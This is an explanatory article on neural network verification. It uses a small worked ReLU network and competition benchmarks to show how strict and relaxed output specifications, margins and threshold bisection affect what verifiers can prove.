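# Specification strength in neural network verification: how strict and relaxed output requirements change the result

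## The question put to a verifier and the answers it can give

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to determine what a trained neural network can output. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. It tries to prove that the network meets the requirement on every input in the range, or to find an input on which the network violates it. Demand comes mostly from fields where a wrong output can cause serious harm, such as aircraft collision avoidance, power systems and vehicle control. Most of the networks are small, because the computation needed for a proof can grow very fast with the size of the network.

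A proof covers only the requirement that somebody wrote down, and nobody can write down everything a network ought to do. Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that no mathematical definition exists of recognising a cat correctly, which is why people train networks for the task. Engineers can still write partial requirements, for instance that a robot's speed command stay below a limit, or that a photograph keep its label when a few pixels change. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds fairness requirements, such as that a loan decision be the same whatever the applicant's gender. Each of these requirements can be worded more strictly or more loosely, and the verifier's answer for the same network can change with the wording.

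### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function, the activation, to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay constant during verification. The usual activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early verifier for such networks, call a unit active when it passes its number through and inactive when it outputs zero. Once it is settled which units are active, the network is a linear function of its input. Verification is difficult because the verifier does not know in advance which units will be active.

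The following network has one input, two ReLU units and one output:

N(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1/2 − x), for x in [0, 1].

| x | ReLU(2x − 1) | ReLU(1/2 − x) | N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both units switch at x = 0.5. To the left of that point, 2x − 1 is negative, so only the other unit contributes and N(x) = x − 1/2, which climbs from −0.5 to 0. To the right, N(x) = 2x − 1, which climbs from 0 to 1. The output rises continuously, so the exact range of N over [0, 1] is [−0.5, 1]. With five inputs and a few hundred units, nobody can work out the range by hand like this, so we need verifiers.

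### Specifications and counterexamples

A specification is a pair of conditions, one on inputs and one on outputs. The inputs that meet the first condition form the input region, and the outputs that meet the second form the allowed set. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) write the statement to be proved in the form nearly everyone uses: for all x in the input region, the network's output N(x) is in the allowed set. An input in the region whose output falls outside the allowed set is a counterexample, and a single counterexample disproves the statement.

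With input region [0, 1] and output condition y ≤ 1, the property holds because the largest output of N is 1. If the output condition is tightened to y ≤ 0.5, the property fails for the same network. The output exceeds 0.5 exactly when 2x − 1 > 0.5, that is, when x > 0.75, so every input above 0.75 and up to 1 is a counterexample. For example, x = 0.76 gives 0.52. The result also depends on the input region. If the region is reduced to [0, 0.75], y ≤ 0.5 holds, since the output at 0.75 is exactly 0.5.

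Specifications from applications have the same shape. One example is a benchmark from the field's annual contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its network generates a camera picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimates the distance from the picture. The input region is a narrow interval of requested distances, together with small ranges for four noise values. The allowed set is a slightly wider interval of estimated distances with the same centre, and the benchmark designers chose how much wider to make it.

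A statement that begins "for all x" covers infinitely many inputs, so tools instead check whether some x in the input region gives an output outside the allowed set. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, writes this counterexample query as a system of constraints requiring that x lies in the region, every layer's equation is satisfied, and the safety condition is false. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds for the whole region. For y ≤ 0.5, the query is to find x between 0 and 1 with N(x) > 0.5, and x = 0.8 is a solution. For y ≤ 1, the query is to find x in the same range with N(x) > 1, which has no solution.

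The reversal can mislead anyone reading a tool's raw output. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the specification file in the competition describes the counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the network passes and "satisfiable" means that it fails.

### Holds, violated, undecided

A verifier can report that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the question is undecided because time ran out or the method ended without a conclusion. The competition's scoring suggests how verifier developers weigh these outcomes. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns nothing, and a wrong answer carries a 150-point penalty.

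A "violated" verdict normally comes with an input that anyone can run through the network to check. This check can be unreliable when the output is near the edge of the allowed set. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the specification on one machine and satisfied it on another because the two machines rounded floating-point numbers differently. In the small network, an input slightly above 0.75 could have this problem under y ≤ 0.5. A "holds" verdict is harder to check because it asserts that no counterexample exists. When two tools in the competition disagree, the one that answered "violated" must produce its counterexample; if it cannot, the organisers credit the one that answered "holds". The organisers name machine-checkable proofs of "holds" as a longer-term goal.

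For now, trusting a "holds" verdict largely means trusting the verifier. A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches the right verdict. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returned "undecided" would be sound. Completeness is harder, and complete verifiers often run out of time in practice. When a complete verifier returns "undecided", it has usually run out of time. An incomplete verifier may also return "undecided" because its method is too coarse for the question, in which case more time would not help.

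Testing a network on many inputs can still miss violations of a specification. At inputs 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the small network outputs −0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.5. These all satisfy y ≤ 0.5, yet a quarter of the input region violates it. Even many more tests can miss a small violation. The specification y ≤ 0.99 fails only for x above 0.995, and a hundred random points all miss that range about six times in ten. The problem gets worse with more input variables. With five, a failure that takes up a tenth of the range of each variable fills only one part in 100,000 of the region's volume. A hundred thousand random tests would miss it entirely more than a third of the time.

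One competition entrant, SobolBox, evaluates the network at well-spread sample points, refines the extreme outputs by numerical optimisation, and compares the result with the specification. Its developer describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. In the competition's regular track it had 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, while the tool with the next most had 5. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that miss the violation by up to a millionth, to allow for rounding, SobolBox's figure rose to 437. Its accepted "violated" answers stayed at 317 while its accepted "holds" answers fell from 1,122 to 740, so all the additional errors were "holds" answers contradicted by another tool's counterexample. Many of those cases are arguable because they sit right at the edge of the allowed set. But strict and relaxed specifications differ at that edge, so a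 tool that is unreliable there is poorly suited to comparing them.

Sampling is still a good way to find counterexamples, and sound verifiers use it for that. The tool NNV, for example, first simulates a fixed number of inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the specification.

### Why the question is hard

For ReLU networks and linear conditions, an algorithm can always answer the question, and Bollig proves the same for a far richer language of specifications. No known algorithm answers it quickly every time. The search for a counterexample is NP-complete, which means that a correct counterexample is quick to check, but also that a method that was fast on every network would yield fast methods for a huge family of logic and scheduling problems for which none is known.

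Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017, but both halves of their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange found and closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). To show that a guess is quick to check, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it, without ruling out that the only counterexamples might be numbers too long to write down in reasonable time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU unit is active. The remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and this also gives a bound on the length of the input.

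The hardness half of the proof translates 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause, an "or" of three terms, is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can compute a clause: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. But a network's inputs are real numbers, and the part of the 2017 construction meant to keep them near 0 or 1 also allows 0.5. A competition benchmark called SAT ReLU uses the repaired translation to encode 100 such puzzles, half of them solvable, as verification problems. Because the right verdicts are known beforehand, the benchmark can reveal a verifier's mistakes.

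In practice, the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. Each is active or inactive, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of one well-studied collision-avoidance network. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem becomes tractable if the number of units has a fixed bound, but otherwise stays NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. However, NP-completeness describes the worst case, and most specifications are easier than that. Over a limited input region many units never switch, and Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore or discard many of the rest. Verification times for the collision-avoidance properties originally ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. A user can expect many quick verdicts, some slow ones and some "undecided"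 results, but cannot reliably predict which it will be.

Most verifiers avoid computing the exact set of outputs. They compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce. If that larger set lies inside the allowed set, the property holds. If it sticks out, nothing follows, because the part that sticks out may contain no real output; Liu and colleagues warn that a solver which returns "violated" at this point can be wrong. For the small network N, bounding the two units separately happens to give the exact range, so a different example is needed. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. Over [−1, 1] its outputs fill [0, 1], but each unit taken alone ranges over [0, 1], so adding the separate bounds gives [0, 2]. The bound has lost the fact that the two units are never positive together. The property y ≤ 1.5 is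 true and this over-approximation cannot prove it. (An over-approximation is a looser description of the network. A relaxed specification is a looser demand on it, and the two are easy to confuse.)

When a bound is too loose to give an answer, the standard remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one again. In the absolute-value network, splitting [−1, 1] at zero leaves one of the two units at zero in each half, so the bound becomes [0, 1] in both halves, which proves y ≤ 1.5. This works because, as Gokavarapu states, a region contains no counterexample if the cases together cover it and none of them contains one. A verifier can split the input region or split on whether a particular unit is active, and it continues until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools of 2025 had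 converged on combining branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors. How much splitting is needed depends partly on the specification. In the example, the first crude bound is enough to prove y ≤ 2 but not y ≤ 1.5.

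## When one specification is stronger than another

Specification A is stronger than specification B if every network that satisfies A also satisfies B. A particular network may still satisfy both or violate both. For example, the small network N satisfies both y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 3 for all inputs in [0, 1], although y ≤ 1 is stronger.

A specification gets stronger when its set of allowed outputs shrinks or its input region grows. In an example from Albarghouthi, one specification requires a film review to keep its "positive" label when somebody adds a few spelling mistakes, and another requires it to keep the label when somebody replaces words with synonyms. Requiring the label to stay the same under either kind of edit covers more inputs, so it is stronger than each of the two alone. A looser condition on the inputs therefore makes a stricter specification, which is easy to get backwards.

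Many pairs of specifications are not comparable. For example, "y ≤ 0.5 on [0, 0.7]" has a tighter limit than "y ≤ 0.9 on [0, 1]" but applies to a smaller region. N satisfies the first, since its largest output on [0, 0.7] is 0.4, but violates the second at x = 0.96, where its output is 0.92. A network that outputs 0.7 everywhere violates the first and satisfies the second.

Incomparable specifications can be hard to spot, because one may look like a weaker version of the other. Suppose an engineer wants to replace a network f with a faster one, g. Albarghouthi first defines full equivalence, which requires f and g to give the same label to every possible image, and calls it very strong. A more practical alternative takes a chosen set of images, makes two variants of each with slightly different brightness, and requires f's label for one variant to match g's label for the other. This alternative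 doesn't imply full equivalence, because it covers far fewer images. Full equivalence doesn't imply the alternative either, because the alternative also requires the label to stay the same when the brightness changes. For example, if g is an exact copy of f, and f gives different labels to the two variants of a chosen image, the networks are fully equivalent but fail the alternative.

### What carries over

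In a comparable pair, the "strict" specification is the stronger one and the "relaxed" specification is the weaker one. The strict input region includes every input in the relaxed one, and the relaxed allowed set includes every output in the strict one. Two short proofs follow from this.

- "Holds" passes from strict to relaxed. Any x in the relaxed region is also in the strict region, so N(x) is in the strict allowed set, and therefore in the relaxed one.
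- A counterexample passes from relaxed to strict. If x is in the relaxed region and N(x) is outside the relaxed allowed set, then x is also in the strict region and N(x) is outside the smaller strict set.

An input that violates a stronger specification may still satisfy a weaker one. For example, the input 0.8 gives the output 0.6, which violates y ≤ 0.5 but satisfies y ≤ 0.8. Similarly, proving a weaker specification such as y ≤ 1 does not prove y ≤ 0.5.

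A verifier can also reuse some of the work from an unfinished run. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, used the search tree and bounds from one run to start the next. If the input region shrinks, everything from the earlier run stays valid, though the bounds may be looser than necessary. If the region grows, old bounds may no longer hold, and the solver may have to reopen branches it had ruled out. Reuse shortened the running time in most of their cases and allowed the solver to finish some problems that had timed out when started from scratch. When only the set of allowed outputs changes, bounds on the network's outputs stay valid whether that set grows or shrinks, because they depend only on the network and the input region.

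### Reading two verdicts together

The table assumes that the strict and relaxed versions share an input region and differ only in the allowed set.

| Strict | Relaxed | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | Every output lies in the strict allowed set. The relaxed run adds nothing about the network. |
| violated | holds | Failures exist, and every failing output lies inside the relaxed allowed set but outside the strict one. |
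| violated | violated | Some inputs fail by more than the relaxation forgives. Other inputs may fail only the strict version. |
| holds | violated | Impossible. At least one verdict is wrong. |

For N on [0, 1], suppose the strict version is y ≤ 0.5 and the relaxed version is y ≤ 1. The strict version is violated and the relaxed one holds, so every failing output is above 0.5 and at most 1. These verdicts limit how large the failures can be, but they don't show how much of the region fails, which here is a quarter. If the relaxed version is y ≤ 0.8 instead, both versions are violated. Inputs above 0.9 break both limits, and those above 0.75 and up to 0.9 break only the strict one, but these proportions can't be worked out from the two verdicts alone. If the relaxed version also has a smaller input region, "violated" followed by "holds" is less informative, because the failing inputs may lie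 in the part of the region that the relaxed version leaves out.

An "undecided" verdict means that the tool did not reach an answer, although the specification still either holds or is violated. When one version of a specification is undecided, the verdict on the other version can sometimes settle it. If the strict version holds, the relaxed one holds too. If the relaxed version is violated, the same counterexample shows that the strict one is also violated.

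The remaining combinations give partial answers. If the relaxed version holds and the strict one is undecided, any output that violates the strict one must lie inside the relaxed allowed set but outside the strict one. If the strict version is violated and the relaxed one is undecided, the strict counterexample is worth checking against the relaxed condition because it may violate both. For N, a verifier that refutes y ≤ 0.5 with x = 0.95 has also refuted y ≤ 0.8, since the output there is 0.9. A counterexample at x = 0.8 would have left y ≤ 0.8 undecided.

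### Contradictory pairs as a test of the verifier

If a tool reports "holds" for the strict version and "violated" for the relaxed one, it has made a mistake, and we can detect it without knowing the right answer. This is useful because right answers are scarce. Xie and Zhang (2022), in *DeepGalaxy*, name the lack of a reference answer as a main obstacle to testing verifiers. They altered networks and specifications, for instance by raising the permitted change to an image from 0.1 to 0.15, and ran three verifiers on the results. Counting a bug whenever one verifier disagreed with the others, they found five, two of which the developers had confirmed by publication.

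This comparison requires several tools and cannot detect an error they all share. A single tool can also be checked for consistency, because the version with 0.15 is stronger than the version with 0.1. If the tool's results were "violated" at 0.1 and "holds" at 0.15, they would contradict each other. Xie and Zhang did not use this check.

Leading tools sometimes return wrong verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a benchmark with 206 problems whose counterexamples are hidden from the usual search methods, exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed 225 problems whose specifications they knew held. Three of the five verifiers they ran falsely reported violations, eight times in all. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerance very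 close to the point where the specification stops holding.

The same team found a more serious bug when they tried problems known to be violated. The specification described the counterexample as several alternatives joined by "or", but one routine in the verifier returned the result for only the last alternative. Comparing a strict and a relaxed version could have exposed this. Suppose the strict version requires −0.6 ≤ y ≤ 0.5 from N, so that a counterexample has y > 0.5 or y < −0.6. N's output can exceed 0.5 but never falls below −0.6, so the faulty routine would return "holds". The relaxed version requires only y ≤ 0.5, which leaves one alternative, so the routine would correctly return "violated".

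Running the network on the claimed counterexample shows which of two contradictory verdicts is wrong. *DelBugV* (2023) uses the same check when two verifiers disagree about the same specification. Looking for contradictions does not catch two wrong verdicts that are consistent with each other. A contradiction can also occur without any programming error if an incomplete solver reports "violated" whenever it fails to find a proof.

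### Relaxing the demand and approximating the network

In this field, "relaxed" can also describe a verifier. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a verifier that replaces the network's exact equations with looser ones that are easier to solve. This over-approximation leaves the specification unchanged. The paper treats the requirement that the output be at least d as a minimisation problem, in which the network is safe exactly when its smallest output over the input region is at least d. The over-approximation gives a lower bound on that smallest output, and the difference between the two is the relaxation gap.

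An example from Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, shows how the two kinds of relaxation differ. Their toy network takes two inputs between −2 and 2 and computes

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

The output y equals −|x₁ + x₂|, so separate bounds on the two units are too loose for the same reason as in the earlier absolute-value network. The smallest output is −4, but the lower bound is −8, so the proof of y > −5 fails even though the requirement holds.

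The user can get a successful proof in two ways. They can relax the requirement to y > −9, which the bound of −8 is enough to prove, or they can split on which unit is active, which raises the bound to −4 in each case and proves the original requirement. The verifier reports "holds" either way, but the proof of the relaxed requirement does not rule out an output of −7. When "holds" follows a failed attempt, a reader should therefore check whether the user changed the requirement or only the proof method.

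Although the verifier fails to prove the specification the user asked about, its bound of −8 still proves a weaker one, y ≥ −8.

### Margin

The margin is the amount by which an output meets its condition (positive) or breaks it (negative). For y ≤ c, the margin at input x is c − N(x). Under y ≤ 0.5, the input 0.8 has margin −0.1 and the input 1 has margin −0.5. For a classifier, Troxell and colleagues use the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

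Whether a specification holds depends on the smallest margin over the input region. Bunel and colleagues use this to give all specifications one form. They add layers to the network so that its output becomes the margin, then check the sign of the smallest value. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the result depends on whether the specification permits equality. The smallest margin of N under y ≤ 1 is zero, so the specification holds, but it would fail under y < 1.

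Raising the limit raises the margin at every input by the same amount, so verdicts at two limits can bound the smallest margin. If y ≤ c is violated but y ≤ c + 0.6 holds, the smallest margin under y ≤ c is negative but no lower than −0.6. For example, it is −0.5 on N when c = 0.5. Testing more relaxations gives tighter bounds on the smallest margin and on the critical threshold, the limit at which the verdict changes.

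Finding the smallest margin exactly is as hard as verification, so Troxell and colleagues estimate it from sampled inputs. The estimate can be too high but never too low, and a negative value means that one of the sampled inputs is a counterexample. Margins are in the units of the output, so a margin of 1 is large for N but tiny for a network whose scores run into the thousands.

### Why difficulty does not rise steadily with strength

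A stronger specification is generally harder to verify as long as it holds, because each tightening leaves less room for error in the verifier's bounds. Once the specification is violated, further tightening usually makes the question easier, since more inputs become counterexamples. The hard cases are therefore around the critical threshold, where the specification goes from holding to being violated.

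Two crude methods show this on N. The first searches for a counterexample by testing random inputs from [0, 1]. The second searches for a proof by cutting [0, 1] into equal pieces and bounding the output on each piece from its value at the centre. Treating the two ReLUs separately gives a maximum rise in output of 3 per unit of input, 2 from one ReLU and 1 from the other, so the output on each piece exceeds its value at the centre by at most 3 times half the piece's width.

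| Specification | Verdict | Smallest margin | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ −1 | violated | −2 | 1 random test |
| y ≤ 0.5 | violated | −0.5 | 4 tests on average |
| y ≤ 0.9 | violated | −0.1 | 20 tests on average |
| y ≤ 0.99 | violated | −0.01 | 200 tests on average |
| y ≤ 1 | holds | 0 | no number of pieces is enough |
| y ≤ 1.01 | holds | 0.01 | 50 pieces |
| y ≤ 1.1 | holds | 0.1 | 5 pieces |
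| y ≤ 3 | holds | 2 | 1 piece |

Real verifiers are much more efficient. Searching in the direction of larger outputs reaches x = 1 almost immediately, and halving only the pieces that fail proves y ≤ 1.01 with 7 pieces. These shortcuts help less in networks with hundreds of units, and the peak around the critical threshold appears in experiments.

Bunel and colleagues ran nearly the same test on trained networks that score a handwritten digit as odd or even. The specification required that the "odd" score never exceed the "even" score by more than a set amount. They changed only that amount, which moved the margin from −10,000 to +10,000. Specifications with a large margin in either direction were easy, and those with a small margin were significantly harder. All the solvers showed this trend, and the team interprets this as a sign that the hard cases are inherently hard, not just hard for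 one method.

Enlarging the input region has a similar effect. Troxell and colleagues placed a region close to a known point where the label changes and ran a leading verifier for up to 300 seconds per problem. The verifier proved all 5 specifications when the region was 0.005 from that point, 4 at a distance of 0.001, and only 1 at 0.0001. Successful proofs took less than 10 seconds on average at each distance, so the harder problems timed out rather than gradually taking longer. The regions also grew by about a third as the distance shrank from 0.005 to 0.0001, which may explain part of the drop.

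Even with a wide margin, a verifier can take a long time to reach a verdict. In one benchmark of digit classifiers, Troxell and colleagues found 16 problems on which simple interval bounds were extremely loose, and they suspect this looseness was the main obstacle.

Benchmark designers deliberately choose hard cases. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), using the same permitted change for every image can leave some problems easy for all tools and others too hard for any, so the team behind one benchmark searched for a value for each image that would make the problem challenging. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) instead tested each of its two digit classifiers at seven values, because the value determines how hard the problem is on a given network. A tool's success rate on a benchmark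 therefore depends partly on how close the designers set the permitted change to the critical threshold, and a user whose requirement is far from that threshold may get verdicts much faster.

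## Intervals and thresholds on a single output

Many networks in this field output a single number, such as a distance, a lifetime or a steering command. The output condition is usually a limit on that number or a range around some value. Several examples below are benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe.

### One bound

The simplest condition on a single output y is a threshold, y ≤ c or y ≥ c. In the benchmark TLLVerifyBench, each network has two inputs between −2 and 2, and both c and the direction of the inequality are chosen at random. The threshold has no practical meaning because the benchmark exists only to compare algorithms.

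In applications, the limit often comes from a decision that depends on the output. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, verified a Boeing network that estimates the probability p that a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground. If p exceeds 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing. The specification required p ≥ 0.75 at every state near a simulated state that led to a collision, and p ≤ 0.75 at every state near one that did not.

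Their verifier could not process the network's last step, the sigmoid p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability. The sigmoid always rises with z, so p ≥ 0.75 exactly when z ≥ ln 3, about 1.10. They therefore left out the sigmoid and put the bound on z instead.

### Two bounds

An interval condition, l ≤ y ≤ u, holds exactly when both of its one-sided conditions hold. Checking them separately shows which side fails.

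The aerospace company Collins contributed a benchmark, Collins RUL, with three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft part from a series of sensor readings. Its "if-then" specifications require the estimate to lie in an expected interval if the readings lie in given ranges. Others start from one recorded set of readings, x₀. The robustness specifications let 2 to 16 of the readings vary by 5% to 40% and require the estimate to stay close to its original value. This can be written as N(x₀) − t ≤ N(x) ≤ N(x₀) + t, where N(x) is the estimate for readings x and t is the tolerance. The monotonicity specifications shift readings by 5% to 20% and require the estimate to move in the right direction. Since N(x₀) is a fixed number computed beforehand, this amounts to one bound, such as N(x) ≤ N(x₀) when the shift indicates more wear.

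An engineer concerned only with safety could drop the lower bound and verify the weaker specification. An estimate that is too high could keep a worn part in service, while one that is too low only causes an early replacement.

The networks described earlier, which draw a vehicle at a requested distance d and then estimate the distance from the picture, come from a benchmark called cGAN. With d₀ as the common centre of the two intervals, r as the half-width for requests and R as the slightly larger half-width for estimates, the specification is:

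|d − d₀| ≤ r implies |N(d, noise) − d₀| ≤ R.

This formula only approximates the real requirement, which is that the estimate match the requested distance. If r is 1 and R is 1.5, the specification holds when the estimate is always within 0.5 of the requested distance. But a "holds" verdict guarantees only that the error is at most 2.5, because the request could be at one end of its range and the estimate at the opposite end of the allowed interval. After a "violated" verdict, it is also unclear which network is at fault, since the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place or the estimator may have misread a good picture.

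Narrower input ranges reduce this slack, and the benchmark NN4Sys uses many of them together. One of its applications is the learned index, a network that predicts where a database stores the record with a given key. If the error has a known limit, the database only has to search near the predicted position. The trouble, as *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) explains, is that the network can output anything for keys that are not in the database. Testing every stored key would not reveal this. The specification therefore covers whole ranges of keys and gives each its own output interval:

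for every i, aᵢ ≤ x ≤ bᵢ implies lᵢ ≤ N(x) ≤ uᵢ.

NN4Sys applies similar error limits to networks that estimate how many records a query will return and networks that choose the quality of a video stream. It also checks that a larger input gives a larger output, which requires comparing two runs of the network.

### A band that moves with the input

The intervals for a learned index form a staircase. A band that follows the input continuously can be much tighter. The small network N from the earlier sections has outputs from −0.5 to 1 on [0, 1], so a fixed interval that contains them all must be 1.5 wide. The straight line 1.5x − 0.5 joins the two ends of its graph, and N is never above that line and at most 0.25 below it. The band

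1.5x − 0.5 − 0.25 ≤ N(x) ≤ 1.5x − 0.5

therefore holds, and it is only 0.25 wide.

The benchmark LinearizeNN uses such bands for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the image. The benchmark's designers had approximated this controller with a set of linear models, each valid on its own part of the input space. Each specification checks that the approximation is good enough:

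Ax + b + U_lb ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + U_ub,

where Ax + b is the linear model and the two U terms are the permitted errors. If it holds, an engineer can analyse the simpler linear model with those errors added, and the conclusions will cover the network too.

The standard file format at the time, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not express a condition that combines inputs and outputs like this, so the designers changed the network. They added a skip connection, which carries the inputs past the hidden layers, and then a linear layer that computes the difference e = N(x) − (Ax + b). The specification then becomes an ordinary interval, U_lb ≤ e ≤ U_ub.

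This makes the condition easy to write but not necessarily easy to prove. For N, bounding the network and the line separately gives −0.5 to 1 for each, which only shows that their difference lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The true range is −0.25 to 0. As with the absolute-value network, separate bounds don't account for both parts receiving the same x.

Designers can also add a calculation to the network to measure how badly a prediction breaks a physical law. The benchmark ml4acopf concerns networks that predict solutions to AC optimal power flow, an optimisation problem for running a power grid. A valid solution balances the power at every junction and keeps power lines, generators and voltages within their limits. A network that predicts continuous values will rarely satisfy the balance equations exactly, so the designers ask whether the worst violation stays within a tolerance τ. For a generator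 that must produce between m and M, the violation of a predicted output g is

v = max(0, g − M, m − g),

and the specification is v ≤ τ. Setting τ to zero gives back the original limits. For the power balance, v is the difference between the net power at a junction and the sum of the flows on its lines, ignoring the sign.

Computing some of these violations requires sines, cosines and squares, which VNN-LIB 1.0 did not support, so the designers built the calculation into the network. A proof then covers both the predictor and the added calculation. If that calculation has a mistake, a correct proof may still allow predictions that break the real limit.

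Such workarounds are becoming less necessary. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, version 2.0 of the format supports nonlinear operations and the linear arithmetic that version 1.0 lacked. Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track came with a version 2.0 specification. However, LinearizeNN's 2026 description still includes the skip connection.

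The table shows the 2025 verdicts of the competition's best tool on four of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Output condition | Holds | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | error limits, monotonicity | 194 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | band around a linear model | 59 | 1 |
| Collins RUL | interval or one bound | 39 | 23 |
| cGAN | interval around the requested distance | 9 | 12 |

These counts depend on the chosen limits and test points. In 2026 the tally for Collins RUL was 45 and 17, although its description still listed three networks. A script picks the test points at random, which probably explains the change. The counts also don't show how close each output came to its limit. A learned index that passes might also have passed with a limit half as large, and a cGAN network that fails might have missed its limit only slightly.

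### Bisection for the critical threshold

The verdict on y ≤ c changes at a single value of c, the largest output in the input region, because if the property holds for one limit, it also holds for every larger one. We can find out how close a verdict was by measuring how far c is from that value.

Bisection finds that point by repeated halving. Start with a threshold where the specification is violated and a larger one where it holds, and test the midpoint. If the specification holds there, the midpoint becomes the new upper end, and otherwise it becomes the new lower end. For N on [0, 1], starting from 0 and 3:

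| Threshold tested | Verdict | Critical threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | holds | 0 and 1.5 |
| 0.75 | violated | 0.75 and 1.5 |
| 1.125 | holds | 0.75 and 1.125 |
| 0.9375 | violated | 0.9375 and 1.125 |
| 1.03125 | holds | 0.9375 and 1.03125 |
| 0.984375 | violated | 0.984375 and 1.03125 |

Twelve tests would narrow the range to less than 0.001. The search can go faster if it uses the verifier's counterexamples and proven bounds as well as its verdicts. If the verifier refutes y ≤ 0.75 with the input 0.95, where the output is 0.9, the lower end of the range can move straight to 0.9. If a proof of y ≤ 1.5 shows that the output never exceeds 1.2, the upper end can move to 1.2.

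Bisection also works when the parameter belongs to the input condition, provided that increasing it always weakens the specification or always strengthens it. With two parameters, such as the size of the input region and the output tolerance, the critical value of each depends on the value chosen for the other.

Even a coarse set of thresholds gives some of this information. Kouvaros and colleagues tested 50 collision states with six sizes of input region, from 0.05 to 1.5. Two states failed at every size, so their critical size is at most 0.05. A third failed from size 1, which puts its critical size between 0.5 and 1, and two more failed only at 1.5, which puts theirs between 1 and 1.5. The other 45 have critical sizes above 1.5. The team suspects that the larger regions include situations with no real danger of collision, where a low probability would be correct.

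### What an undecided verdict does to the search

An "undecided" verdict at the midpoint doesn't show which half contains the critical threshold. Bisection is likely to produce such a verdict eventually, because its midpoints approach the threshold, where specifications tend to be hardest to decide.

A cautious user can treat "undecided" as "violated" and continue the search at higher thresholds. The upper end of the final range is then still a proved limit, but it may be higher than necessary. For example, the earlier method of cutting [0, 1] into equal pieces, with five pieces, can prove y ≤ c for N only when c is at least 1.1. For c between 1 and 1.1, no counterexample exists but the method cannot find a proof, so the search ends near 1.1 although the critical threshold is 1. Treating "undecided" as "holds" is unsafe because the search could end at a limit that the network's output exceeds.

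A report is more informative if it gives the highest threshold shown to be violated and the lowest one proven to hold, each found by a separate search. This produces three ranges, for instance "violated up to 0.99, holds from 1.1, unknown between". With a single number, a reader can't tell whether it reflects the network's outputs or the verifier's limits, which matters when comparing two networks. One may have a lower reported threshold because its outputs are better, or because its structure is easier for the verifier to bound.

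Rounding also limits the precision. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues re-ran each claimed counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but the result did not count as evidence against a tool that had answered "holds". They had found that accepting near misses as full counterexamples changes the problem, because loosening the constraints can turn a specification that holds into one that is violated. For outputs of ordinary size, bisecting much more finely than 10⁻⁴ is therefore of little use.

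### The gliding-drone study

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold to compare differently trained versions of one drone controller. The drone is a simulated glider a few centimetres long, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its centre of mass and should follow a straight line that descends one unit for every unit forward.

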